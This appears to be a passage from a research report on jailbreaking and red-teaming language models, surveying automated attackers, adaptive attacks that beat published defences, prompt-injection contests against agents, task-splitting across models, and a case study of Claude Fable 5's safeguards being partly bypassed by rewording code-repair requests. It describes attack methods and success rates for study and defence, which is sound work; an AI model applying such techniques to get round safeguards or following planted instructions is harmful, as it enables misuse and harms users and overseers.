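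When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the 70 requests directly, no target gave a top-scoring answer to more than about 4% of them, so the conversations clearly made a difference. But a single direct request is a weak comparison for a ten-turn conversation, and the experiment did not test how well an untrained person would have done with the same ten turns.

Running the attacks took no human skill, but preparing them did. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote the attacking models' instructions, included a list of persuasion techniques and refined the text through extensive pretesting. The models mostly used the listed techniques and showed little creativity beyond them. This is good evidence that experts can put their knowledge into instructions that unskilled people can use, but it gives little reason to think these models could have invented a jailbreak themselves. The models date from 2025, and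 newer ones may well be more inventive.

The targets were also lightly defended. Each had a generic one-line system prompt, and Hagendorff and colleagues describe no separate classifiers, monitoring or account bans. The researchers could not check the accuracy of every answer. A novice relying on an attacking model would have the same difficulty and would be less able to tell working instructions from plausible but wrong ones.

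Safeguards on the attacking model can also hinder automated attacks. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew from a conversation after it identified the content it had obtained as harmful. Developers can strengthen this behaviour in models they host, although users of open-weight models can remove it.

### The gap between attacker and target

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) measures how an attacker model's general ability affects its success. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues removed the refusal training from 22 open-weight models by retraining them on about 1,500 harmful examples, then used them to attack 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings. The attackers used four published methods that imitate human red-teamers, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. The analysis used the most successful method for each pairing.

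As a measure of ability they took scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Models with higher scores were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets. To combine the two effects, Panfilov and colleagues converted each score x, as a fraction between 0 and 1, with the logit function:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The capability gap, δ, is the attacker's converted score minus the target's. The success rate then follows

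logit(success rate) = kδ + c

which is an S-shaped curve. The median line across targets had a k of 1.73 and a c of −0.79. An attacker with the same exam score as its target has a δ of 0, and the formula gives it a success rate of about 31%.

Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast how well a human red-teamer would do against future models, assuming the person would score 0.898 on the exam. The predicted success rate is 89% against a target that scores 0.62, 11% against one that scores 0.95, and below 1% against one that scores 0.99. If the forecast is right, unaided people will become much less of a threat as models improve. Human testers will also find fewer jailbreaks, and a developer could mistake that decline for stronger safeguards against all attackers.

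The forecast holds the attacker's ability fixed, but attackers can use models too, and AISI estimates that open-weight models are only months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. On this curve, the attack success rate stays the same as models improve if the capability gap between attacking and target models doesn't change.

These results seem to conflict with the competition data that Davies described, in which scores on a science exam explained only a tenth of the variation in robustness. Panfilov and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 between a target's exam score and the highest success rate against it. But their targets ranged from a one-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's o3, and a wide range makes a relationship easier to see. They also excluded four early Llama models from that calculation because these were much harder to break than expected from their scores, probably because of heavy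 safety training. Among frontier models with similar abilities, differences in safeguards could easily matter more than differences in exam scores.

The curve also uses general ability as a stand-in for skill at attacking, but specialised training can improve a model's attacks without improving its general ability. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, describes specially trained attackers with only a billion parameters that can jailbreak much larger models. Exam scores would badly underestimate such attackers. Panfilov and colleagues point out that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones. Someone would then have to retrain them, which takes more skill than running finished software.

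The attackers' success correlated more strongly with scores on the exam's social-science sections than with scores on its science and engineering sections. This is a reason for developers to test how manipulative a model can be as well as how much it knows about pathogens and hacking, though it does not prove that being persuasive makes a model a good attacker.

### Why fixed tests predict little

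Researchers who propose a new defence often report that almost no attacks get past it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original evaluations had used fixed sets of known attack prompts, or general-purpose attack software that had not been adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used automated searches, tuned to each defence, that propose prompts, score the results and use the scores to improve the next batch. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

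The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that rely on carefully worded instructions had let through as few as 1% of attacks in a fixed test, but an adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks, rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters, failed 71% of the time. Against MELON, which depends partly on a hidden prompt, a search run without any knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one run with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time, so keeping the defence secret gave only modest protection.

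Most of the twelve defences guard against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf. Only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks beat RPO 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers 100% of the time. Hughes and colleagues' random search had reached 52% against a Circuit Breakers model with 10,000 attempts per request. The two teams scored answers differently, but the gap suggests that revising an attack in response to failures can work much better than varying it at random.

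Designers can train a new defence on the prompts in a fixed test, or on similar ones, so a low attack success rate may show only that the defence blocks those prompts. Nasr and colleagues say that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. If so, a fixed test can rank defences in the wrong order as well as overstate how well they all work.

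Failing a fixed test is more informative than passing one, because a system that cannot stop old attacks will presumably not stop new ones either. Developers therefore have good reason to keep running such tests after every update.

Nasr and colleagues showed that the defences could fail, but they assumed that the attacker had ample computing power and did not try to measure how much each attack needed. In attacks on the filters, their search also received each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service need not show its users. Three of the four filters were small classifiers, and none of the twelve defences was the production system that protects Claude or ChatGPT. The results are a strong reason to distrust claims based on fixed tests, but they do not measure how often attacks would succeed against the safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT.

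People still found attacks that the software missed. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This compares a program with the combined efforts of a large group, so it does not show that a typical person beats the software. But it suggests that, in 2025, a developer who relied only on automated testing would have missed attacks that a large public contest could find.

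### What defenders gain

Developers can run the same searches with better access than attackers have, and they can repeat the whole test whenever they change something.

Attacks may also need less specialist labour. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents a system in which an operator describes a goal in ordinary language and AI agents assemble and run the attacks. In the builders' own case study, the system ran 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours with no human-written code, and roughly 85% succeeded. They say such work normally takes weeks. A target that fails 85% of the time is easy to attack, so the result is better evidence of speed than of an ability to find rare failures in a well-defended product. An attacker with access to a similar system would save the same labour.

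*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends relying mainly on automated tests and keeping human experts for the most complex or novel attacks. This is sensible because experts are scarce.

Automated attacks also produce training data. Hughes and colleagues suggest training models on successful attacks so that they resist similar ones. Collecting attacks once and training on them may not help much, because three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had taken roughly that approach. In image recognition, the training that worked kept generating fresh attacks against the current version of the model, and it still protected only against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI takes half of its test prompts for GPT-6 Astra from an attacking model kept out of training, which is a reasonable way to check whether protection extends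 beyond the kinds of attack used in training.

Developers can also estimate the effect of a very large attack without running it. Schaeffer and colleagues' method uses a limited number of attempts to estimate how the chance of success varies between requests, then calculates how the average success rate would rise with more attempts. On synthetic data, it estimated the power-law exponent as accurately as the usual method while using between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the computation. Like Jones and colleagues' forecasts, it does not account for an attacker who changes method.

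Extra computing helps both attackers and defenders. Panfilov and colleagues cite one study in which models resisted attacks better when they spent more computing on reasoning, and another in which attackers succeeded more often when they spent more on generating prompts. They also cite a 2025 study by Howe and colleagues of training models to resist attacks, which concluded that attackers gained more from additional computing than defenders did. That is a reason to doubt that developers can solve the problem through training alone. The comparison may not apply to a service that also uses classifiers, monitoring and bans, which can make each attempt more expensive. A better test would give both sides equal budgets, let them take turns, and record how much the next jailbreak costs after each fix.

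OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours on automated search for GPT-5.6, yet AISI's testers kept finding universal cyber jailbreaks, so extensive automated search does not seem to remove the need for experts. However, OpenAI may still have been running the search during some of AISI's tests, and the search presumably removed weaknesses that less skilled attackers would have found. At an invented price of $1 per chip-hour, the same money would buy 1,400 hours of expert work at $500 an hour. Expert work might well have been better value for cyber jailbreaks, but a developer can rent more chips much faster than it can find more testers as skilled as AISI's.

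## How new capabilities add places to attack

Adding chips and testers lets a developer keep up only if the amount to test grows slowly. Almost everything that makes a model more useful also gives attackers another way to reach it, including longer inputs, images, tools, custom training, and knowledge of subjects that earlier models knew too little about to be dangerous. One safeguard can protect many of these points of attack, so full coverage is less hopeless than a simple count of them makes it look.

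### Longer inputs, custom models and split tasks

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). During 2023 the largest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, published in 2024, described an attack that this growth made possible. The attack fills a very long prompt with a particular kind of text, and it became more effective as the prompt got longer, roughly following a power law. Testers could not have found it on the models of a year earlier, because the prompt would not have fitted.

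That attack is old now, but long inputs can change a model's safety behaviour even without it. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that longer inputs weaken this behaviour even when all the added text is harmless. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, refusal rates shifted unpredictably as the input grew, and rose for some models. Some of this may be general decline, since performance had dropped sharply by the time inputs reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models that accept more than a million. Results from short prompts therefore don't predict whether a model will refuse more or less often on long ones, so a developer that offers long inputs has to test them separately.

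Long conversations have had less attention than they deserve. As late as August 2025, *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) observed that jailbreak research had mostly looked at single prompts. Testing only single prompts misses a good deal, since Hagendorff and colleagues' ten-turn conversations obtained many harmful answers that a single direct request did not.

Fine-tuning access lets a customer train a copy of the model further on their own examples. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and remove its refusal training, as Panfilov and colleagues did. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning has more control, because it can inspect the training examples and keep using its classifiers with the finished model. But each customer then has a slightly different model that nobody has red-teamed.

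In all of these cases the attacker has to get a guarded model to do something it should refuse, but an attacker who splits a task between models may not need to. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a capable model and the easy, malicious part to a weaker model that rarely refused. On a set of 300 tasks that required writing a working program with a deliberate security hole, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

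That pair showed the largest gain. Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help, while Llama 2 13B reached only 4% even with help. GPT-4 graded the programs, which is not as good as having security experts grade them. Nobody jailbroke Claude in any of these runs, so a jailbreak bounty would not have paid anyone for reporting them.

An attacker can also split a task across conversations with a single model. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that a monitor has to track earlier conversations to catch this, because each piece looks harmless by itself. Detection is harder when the attacker uses several accounts. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), signals such as timing and similar wording link the accounts only imperfectly, and a monitor that links accounts on too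 little evidence will block harmless users.

Finally, better models are dangerous in more domains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also describes growing evidence that real attackers are using AI in cyber operations. By April 2026, OpenAI had a separate set of classifiers and account checks for cyberattacks. Each new domain needs its own policy, test questions and experts.

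### Hostile users and planted instructions

Once a model can read email, browse the web or open files, the user is no longer the only possible attacker. Someone without an account can attack it by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a message or web page that somebody's agent will read. In that case the user is the victim, so banning the account would punish the wrong person and checking the user's identity would not help. Good results against hostile users are therefore weak evidence of protection against planted instructions, and vice versa.

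Gray Swan and AISI tested AI agents in a month-long public competition in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, for a share of $171,800 in prizes. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and health care. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants repeatedly got every model to break the rules in every kind of task they tried.

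| Violation | Success rate, hostile user | Success rate, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting conflicting objectives | 7.0% | No figure |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These rates are per session, and a session could apparently include several attempts, since only about 3% of all attempts succeeded. Contestants chose their own targets and methods, so the comparison is not controlled. But planted instructions succeeded at least three times as often in every category with both figures, and almost nine times as often at getting agents to take prohibited actions, the category that grows most when a developer gives a model more tools.

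Gray Swan then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. A single try got the model to break the rules in 20% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the model, and ten tries were enough in nearly all the tasks for most models. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, much as in the data Davies presented, which probably came from this competition.

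These results have limited relevance to weapons. The prohibited content included scams and malicious code. Contestants worked through Gray Swan's own website, so account bans presumably weren't a factor.

A second contest, in late 2025, dealt only with planted instructions. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are rates per attempt, so they don't show an improvement on the 27.1% from the spring. Unlike most real attackers, contestants could see the user's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But a 0.5% success rate may be enough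 for an attacker who can send thousands of emails for almost nothing.

Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. But contestants could reuse a method that worked, and Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so the rise doesn't show that contestants kept finding new weaknesses at a steady rate. The researchers would have to count distinct techniques, as the Good-Turing estimate requires, to learn whether the supply of weaknesses was running out.

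In eight scenarios of the same contest, the agent operated a computer by looking at screenshots. Attacks there succeeded 3.1% of the time, compared with 4.8% for agents with text-based tools and 2.5% for coding agents. Image input was therefore not an unusually weak point overall, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro the rate was 16.2%, nearly double its rate with text-based tools. Three models could not take part in these scenarios because they don't accept images, which illustrates how a new capability adds a place to attack. The contest had no audio scenarios, so its results don't cover agents that listen to speech.

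Gray Swan has tried to keep up by repeating the contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week public bounty for planted instructions that work on agent products already in use. Testing real products is a clear improvement on testing simulated tools.

Since 2025, some agents have also begun to keep memory, instructions and reusable skills between sessions, and a planted instruction that gets into any of these can affect every later task. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generates tests for such agents automatically. Li and colleagues tested seven agent programs with four frontier models on 330 cases. Most of the combinations failed more than half of the cases, and the rest avoided this only by becoming much less useful. They chose the cases partly because the attacks worked, so an average attack would succeed less often.

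*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, divides an agent's attack surface into four layers: the servers it runs on, the connections to its tools, the agent's behaviour and the model itself. A scanner that looks for known software flaws can find an unprotected server, but testing the model takes large numbers of jailbreak attempts and a judge to score the answers. Someone who is very good at one of these jobs may not be able to do the other, so more hours from jailbreak testers won't cover the whole attack surface.

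### Counting the combinations

Suppose a developer guards five domains in four products, which accept three types of input and allow three forms of interaction: a single question, a long conversation and a task with tools. That makes

5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180

combinations. If testers divide 1,000 hours equally, each combination gets 5.6 hours. Now the developer adds one domain, one product, one input type and one form of interaction, which could easily happen within a year. There are then

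6 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 480

combinations, and each gets 2.1 hours. The developer would need about 2,700 hours of testing just to stay where it was.

Neither figure would be much reassurance about a single combination. By the rule of three, 5.6 hours without a jailbreak rules out only rates above about one every two hours, and 2.1 hours rules out only rates above about one every 42 minutes. Real testing is also far less evenly spread. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty covered only biology questions in Codex Desktop from a fresh chat, which is roughly one combination.

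An attacker needs only one serious vulnerability. If each combination independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one, the chance of at least one would be 16% with 180 combinations and 38% with 480.

### What the count leaves out

Testing one combination must reveal something about the others, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. If the same classifier reads every answer about biology, it hardly matters whether the answer is going to a phone or a web browser, so an hour spent attacking the classifier in one product gives its developers useful evidence about the other products.

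The table shows how much the assumption matters. The second row uses an assumption from software testing, that most failures depend on at most two features, such as a certain product with a certain type of input. Twenty well-chosen combinations cover every pair of features in the first case, and thirty do in the second.

| What testers have to cover | Number before | Number after | Hours each, before | Hours each, after |
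|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 180 | 480 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Every pair of features | 20 | 30 | 50 | 33 |
| One classifier per domain | 5 | 6 | 200 | 167 |
| One safeguard for everything | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With one classifier per domain, the same four additions reduce the hours per classifier by only 17%, compared with 63% per combination in the first row. So the dispute about whether testing can keep pace is largely about how far a defence that works in one place also works in others.

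There is some direct evidence that resistance to attack carries over from one setting to another. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are Anthropic staff, ran 28 jailbreaks against the company's biology classifier on three Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks got almost nothing past the classifier on any of the three. Claude Opus 4.5's resistance also carried over reasonably well in the contest where attackers planted instructions for AI agents to follow, with attacks succeeding about 1% of the time or less in all three kinds of agent work. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, which suggests that a defence strong enough for difficult attacks will usually stop easy ones.

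But a shared defence also fails everywhere at once. In Zhu and colleagues' study, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifier, depending on the model. Attacks on agents also work across many scenarios and models. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, a single template with small changes worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also beat each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A developer that relies on one safeguard for 480 combinations has an easier system to test, but it should expect a successful jailbreak to be worth much more.

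Defences seem to carry over least well between domains. AISI's testers needed hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow kind of biological misuse, but only minutes for other harmful requests. If that is typical, adding a domain creates much more work than adding a product.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a review of prompt injection, argue that the number of possible attacks doesn't matter much, because effective attacks use only a few basic mechanisms. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible attack texts just 50 tokens long, too many to test even in one product. But they sort the mechanisms into six classes, and 77% of the 4,663 attack templates they labelled from public test sets used only one or two of those classes. On this view, a new tool or file format mostly gives attackers another way to deliver a familiar attack.

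Testers could achieve full coverage if they only had to try six classes of attack one by one, but they often don't try them all. The test sets commonly used to evaluate defences for agents cover two to four of the six. In a contest where attackers could adapt to the defences of a simulated email assistant, 69% of the sampled attacks disguised their text in some way, compared with 5% in the ordinary test sets, so attackers moved towards what the standard tests neglect. Damianakis and Psounis present the six classes as a hypothesis. They also found that many real incidents depended on how the text reached the model, which their classes leave out, so new routes may matter more than their scheme implies.

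Automation makes it much cheaper to test many kinds of attack. Li and colleagues classify their tests by nine kinds of harm, twelve attack strategies, two stages of an attack and five places where an agent stores information, which gives 1,080 combinations. Their 330 published cases can cover at most 31% of these. But they report a cost of less than $0.10 per successful test, so one for every combination would cost about $100, if every combination is possible. They had to steer the generator towards neglected combinations because it otherwise kept producing familiar ones. One success per combination shows that an attack exists, but gives little information about how hard it would be to find another after a repair.

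It would be sensible to split the 1,000 hours between shallow and deep testing. Half an hour per combination is enough to check that the classifier is connected and working, and would take 240 hours for all 480 combinations. The deployment error in Anthropic's first bounty was a fault of this kind. The remaining 760 hours would go to attacks on six domain classifiers, or about 127 hours each. The plan fails for any combination that the shared classifiers don't cover, such as a task split between two companies' models. A growing attack surface is most worrying in these cases.

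### Whether jailbroken models still give good answers

More places to attack would matter less if jailbreaks ruined the model's answers. The drop in performance that a jailbreak causes, called the jailbreak tax, can be large. The two attacks that Anthropic tried on Claude Opus 4 scatter the request through a longer text and disguise the answer. One cut the model's score on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%, and the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second.

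Newer models lose much less performance when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues applied their 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score (20.4 percentage points), while Claude Opus 4.6 with its thinking set to the maximum lost 7.7% (7.1 points). At that setting, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 also did better on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, so an attacker can get more capability from a jailbroken new model than from an older model at full performance.

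Much of the improvement comes from reading disguised text. Opus 4.5 could decode some encoded requests that Haiku 4.5 could not. A useless jailbreak can therefore become useful on a more capable model without being changed, so a developer that dismissed a report because the answers were nonsense may need to test it again on each new model.

The best attacks barely reduce the quality of the model's answers. Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowered Opus 4.6's scores by only 2%, and versions that evaded the classifier more successfully did not make the answers any worse. Fine-tuning also seems to do little damage. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikolić and colleagues, which found a performance loss close to zero for fine-tuning and above 90% for some attacks that use another model to reword the request.

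The 7.7% figure has several limitations. One developer made all the models and ran the study, and the questions were harmless and multiple-choice. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average includes many attacks that nobody could use today. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues reported the best of ten ways of asking the question. A casual attacker might not find the best one, though a determined attacker would presumably try several.

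Jailbreaks also reduce performance more on harder tasks. Averaged over all the models, the drop was 12.0% on a test that mostly needs recall and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on a longer task with tools, it was 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Compounding errors might explain this. If a jailbreak makes each step of a ten-step task 7.7% less likely to succeed, and every step must succeed, the chance of finishing falls by 55%. A jailbroken frontier model may now give an attacker facts with almost no loss of performance, but it probably still does considerably worse on long tasks.

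## Claude Fable 5: tests before release and what followed

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much one jailbreak could help an attacker, and the dispute took Claude Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic had already published the results of several outside tests and a forecast of how long the safeguards would last, so this is a rare case where a developer's expectations can be compared with what happened.

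### The forecast

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software, and offered Fable 5 to everyone. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic reports that with the safeguards off, the model wrote a complete working exploit for flaws in Firefox in 88.4% of 250 trials. Claude Opus 4.8, the company's most capable public model until then, did so in 8.8%.

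Anthropic gave Fable 5 a two-stage classifier system to keep that ability from the public, like the one it had described in January. The first stage is a probe that reads the model's internal activity. On most of Anthropic's products, Opus 4.8 answers requests that the system blocks. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives a hacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does, but this is true only while the classifiers work. On one exploit-writing benchmark, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but after an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5 may have done a fair amount of work first.

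Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. The forecast is a minimum, but if Anthropic had expected the classifiers to last for months, it would presumably have said so. It also didn't say how many experts it had in mind or how much they would have to unlock before the safeguards counted as broken.

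### What testers had found by launch day

Most of the tests used a set of realistic hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so a tester's failure was probably due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability in the model.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, some steps of longer tasks |
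| Public bounty, run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
| Private bounty, run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, and about five more on another method | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
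| 10a Labs | Probably the same version of Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single questions |

At launch, Anthropic said that a bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. According to the system card, participants spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8. The same classifier protects Fable 5, but Anthropic had to train a separate probe for each model, which it lists as a caveat.

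Fable 5 itself seems to have been tested much less. The public bounty's 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours averaged 36 seconds each, so most were probably short and quickly blocked. If the private bounty's entrants worked at the same pace, their 2,000 submissions took about 20 hours. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 20 hours rules out only rates above about one every seven hours. The absence of task-specific jailbreaks is even weaker evidence, because at the public bounty's rate of two per 100,000 attempts, 2,000 submissions would produce an average of 0.04 such jailbreaks.

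Private entrants may well have spent longer on each submission. But participants in both bounties faced restrictions that a paying customer can avoid. They had no API access, which prevented heavily automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic later continued the private bounty with hourly pay because the work was so difficult that people needed another incentive to stay interested.

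AISI's result is more informative because its testers attacked the safeguards that Anthropic was about to launch. Within a few hours, they had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task, but not reliably for a whole one. AISI was still modifying the attack when Fable 5 went on sale. It warned that it had little time to test and had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so the times do not measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models.

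The unnamed partner tested the same launch safeguards with a fixed list of 30 published jailbreaks and got no harmful answers, although AISI's experts had partly beaten those safeguards within hours. Nasr and colleagues' work would lead one to expect a difference like this.

Trajectory Labs came closest to testing the forecast of several days. Its testers already had an attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. The adapted attack then got the protected Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw, but the testers found no attack that worked across all the tasks.

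The largest measured improvement was against Anthropic's automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training that could back up and try again after a block. It completed 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic regards the 5% as a minor weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. But Anthropic had trained the classifiers on attacks from its automated systems, so they may have been unusually good at stopping this attacker.

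### From release to suspension

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the date several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Someone who publishes jailbreaks under the name Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5, and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak of its core safeguards. Anthropic said Pliny had gotten the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, which is possible with nearly every language model, but that the separate classifiers still worked. It added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information available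 elsewhere.

That reply is consistent with how the layers work, but it relies on a narrower definition of "jailbreak" than most people would use. It also depends on Anthropic's own reading of the answers. The company said a wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

The bounty company 0DIN ran its collection of known jailbreaks against the model in the same week. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The decline is encouraging, but the suspension cut 0DIN's testing short, so 11 is a minimum. Hall does not say what the 11 jailbreaks got the model to do, and they may have had nothing to do with weapons or hacking. He also blames the suspension on Pliny's post, whereas Anthropic and the news reports trace it to researchers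 at Amazon.

Those researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software despite its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what happened next, based on interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call he had scheduled for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

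According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Accounts of Friday differ. An official said the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner as exporting it, even inside the country, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. Fable 5 had been available for a little over three days.

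### A failure, a breach of the margin or a harmless result

The public knows Amazon's report mainly through Anthropic and through Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read it at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it, and the researchers then turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

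A safeguard failed in the ordinary sense, because the model declined a request and then did much of the same work when the researchers reworded it. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could learn from the repair where the flaw was. In July, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should stop, which includes exploit development. The demonstration code, though simple, seems to belong in that category.

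Government officials believed that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they were below the level Mythos had set. On this view, it matters little that a weaker model could produce the same output, because a gap in a more dangerous model's safeguards could do more harm if someone widened it. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said that a quick fix or pause would have avoided the order.

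Anthropic defended itself by pointing to its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. It had made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In its post on the model's return, Anthropic described three degrees of jailbreak: minor jailbreaks, which get only into the margin or a little beyond; narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour; and universal jailbreaks. It classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

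To support this, Anthropic gave the same work to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Anthropic also asked eight models to write the demonstration code, and all of them could, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

Moussouris went further and argued that there had been no bypass. Defenders repair code and test the repairs every day, and she thought no developer could block this without making the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Their support shows that they had little fear of this kind of help, but it doesn't independently confirm what Amazon found, because Moussouris seems to have been the only outside expert who had read the report.

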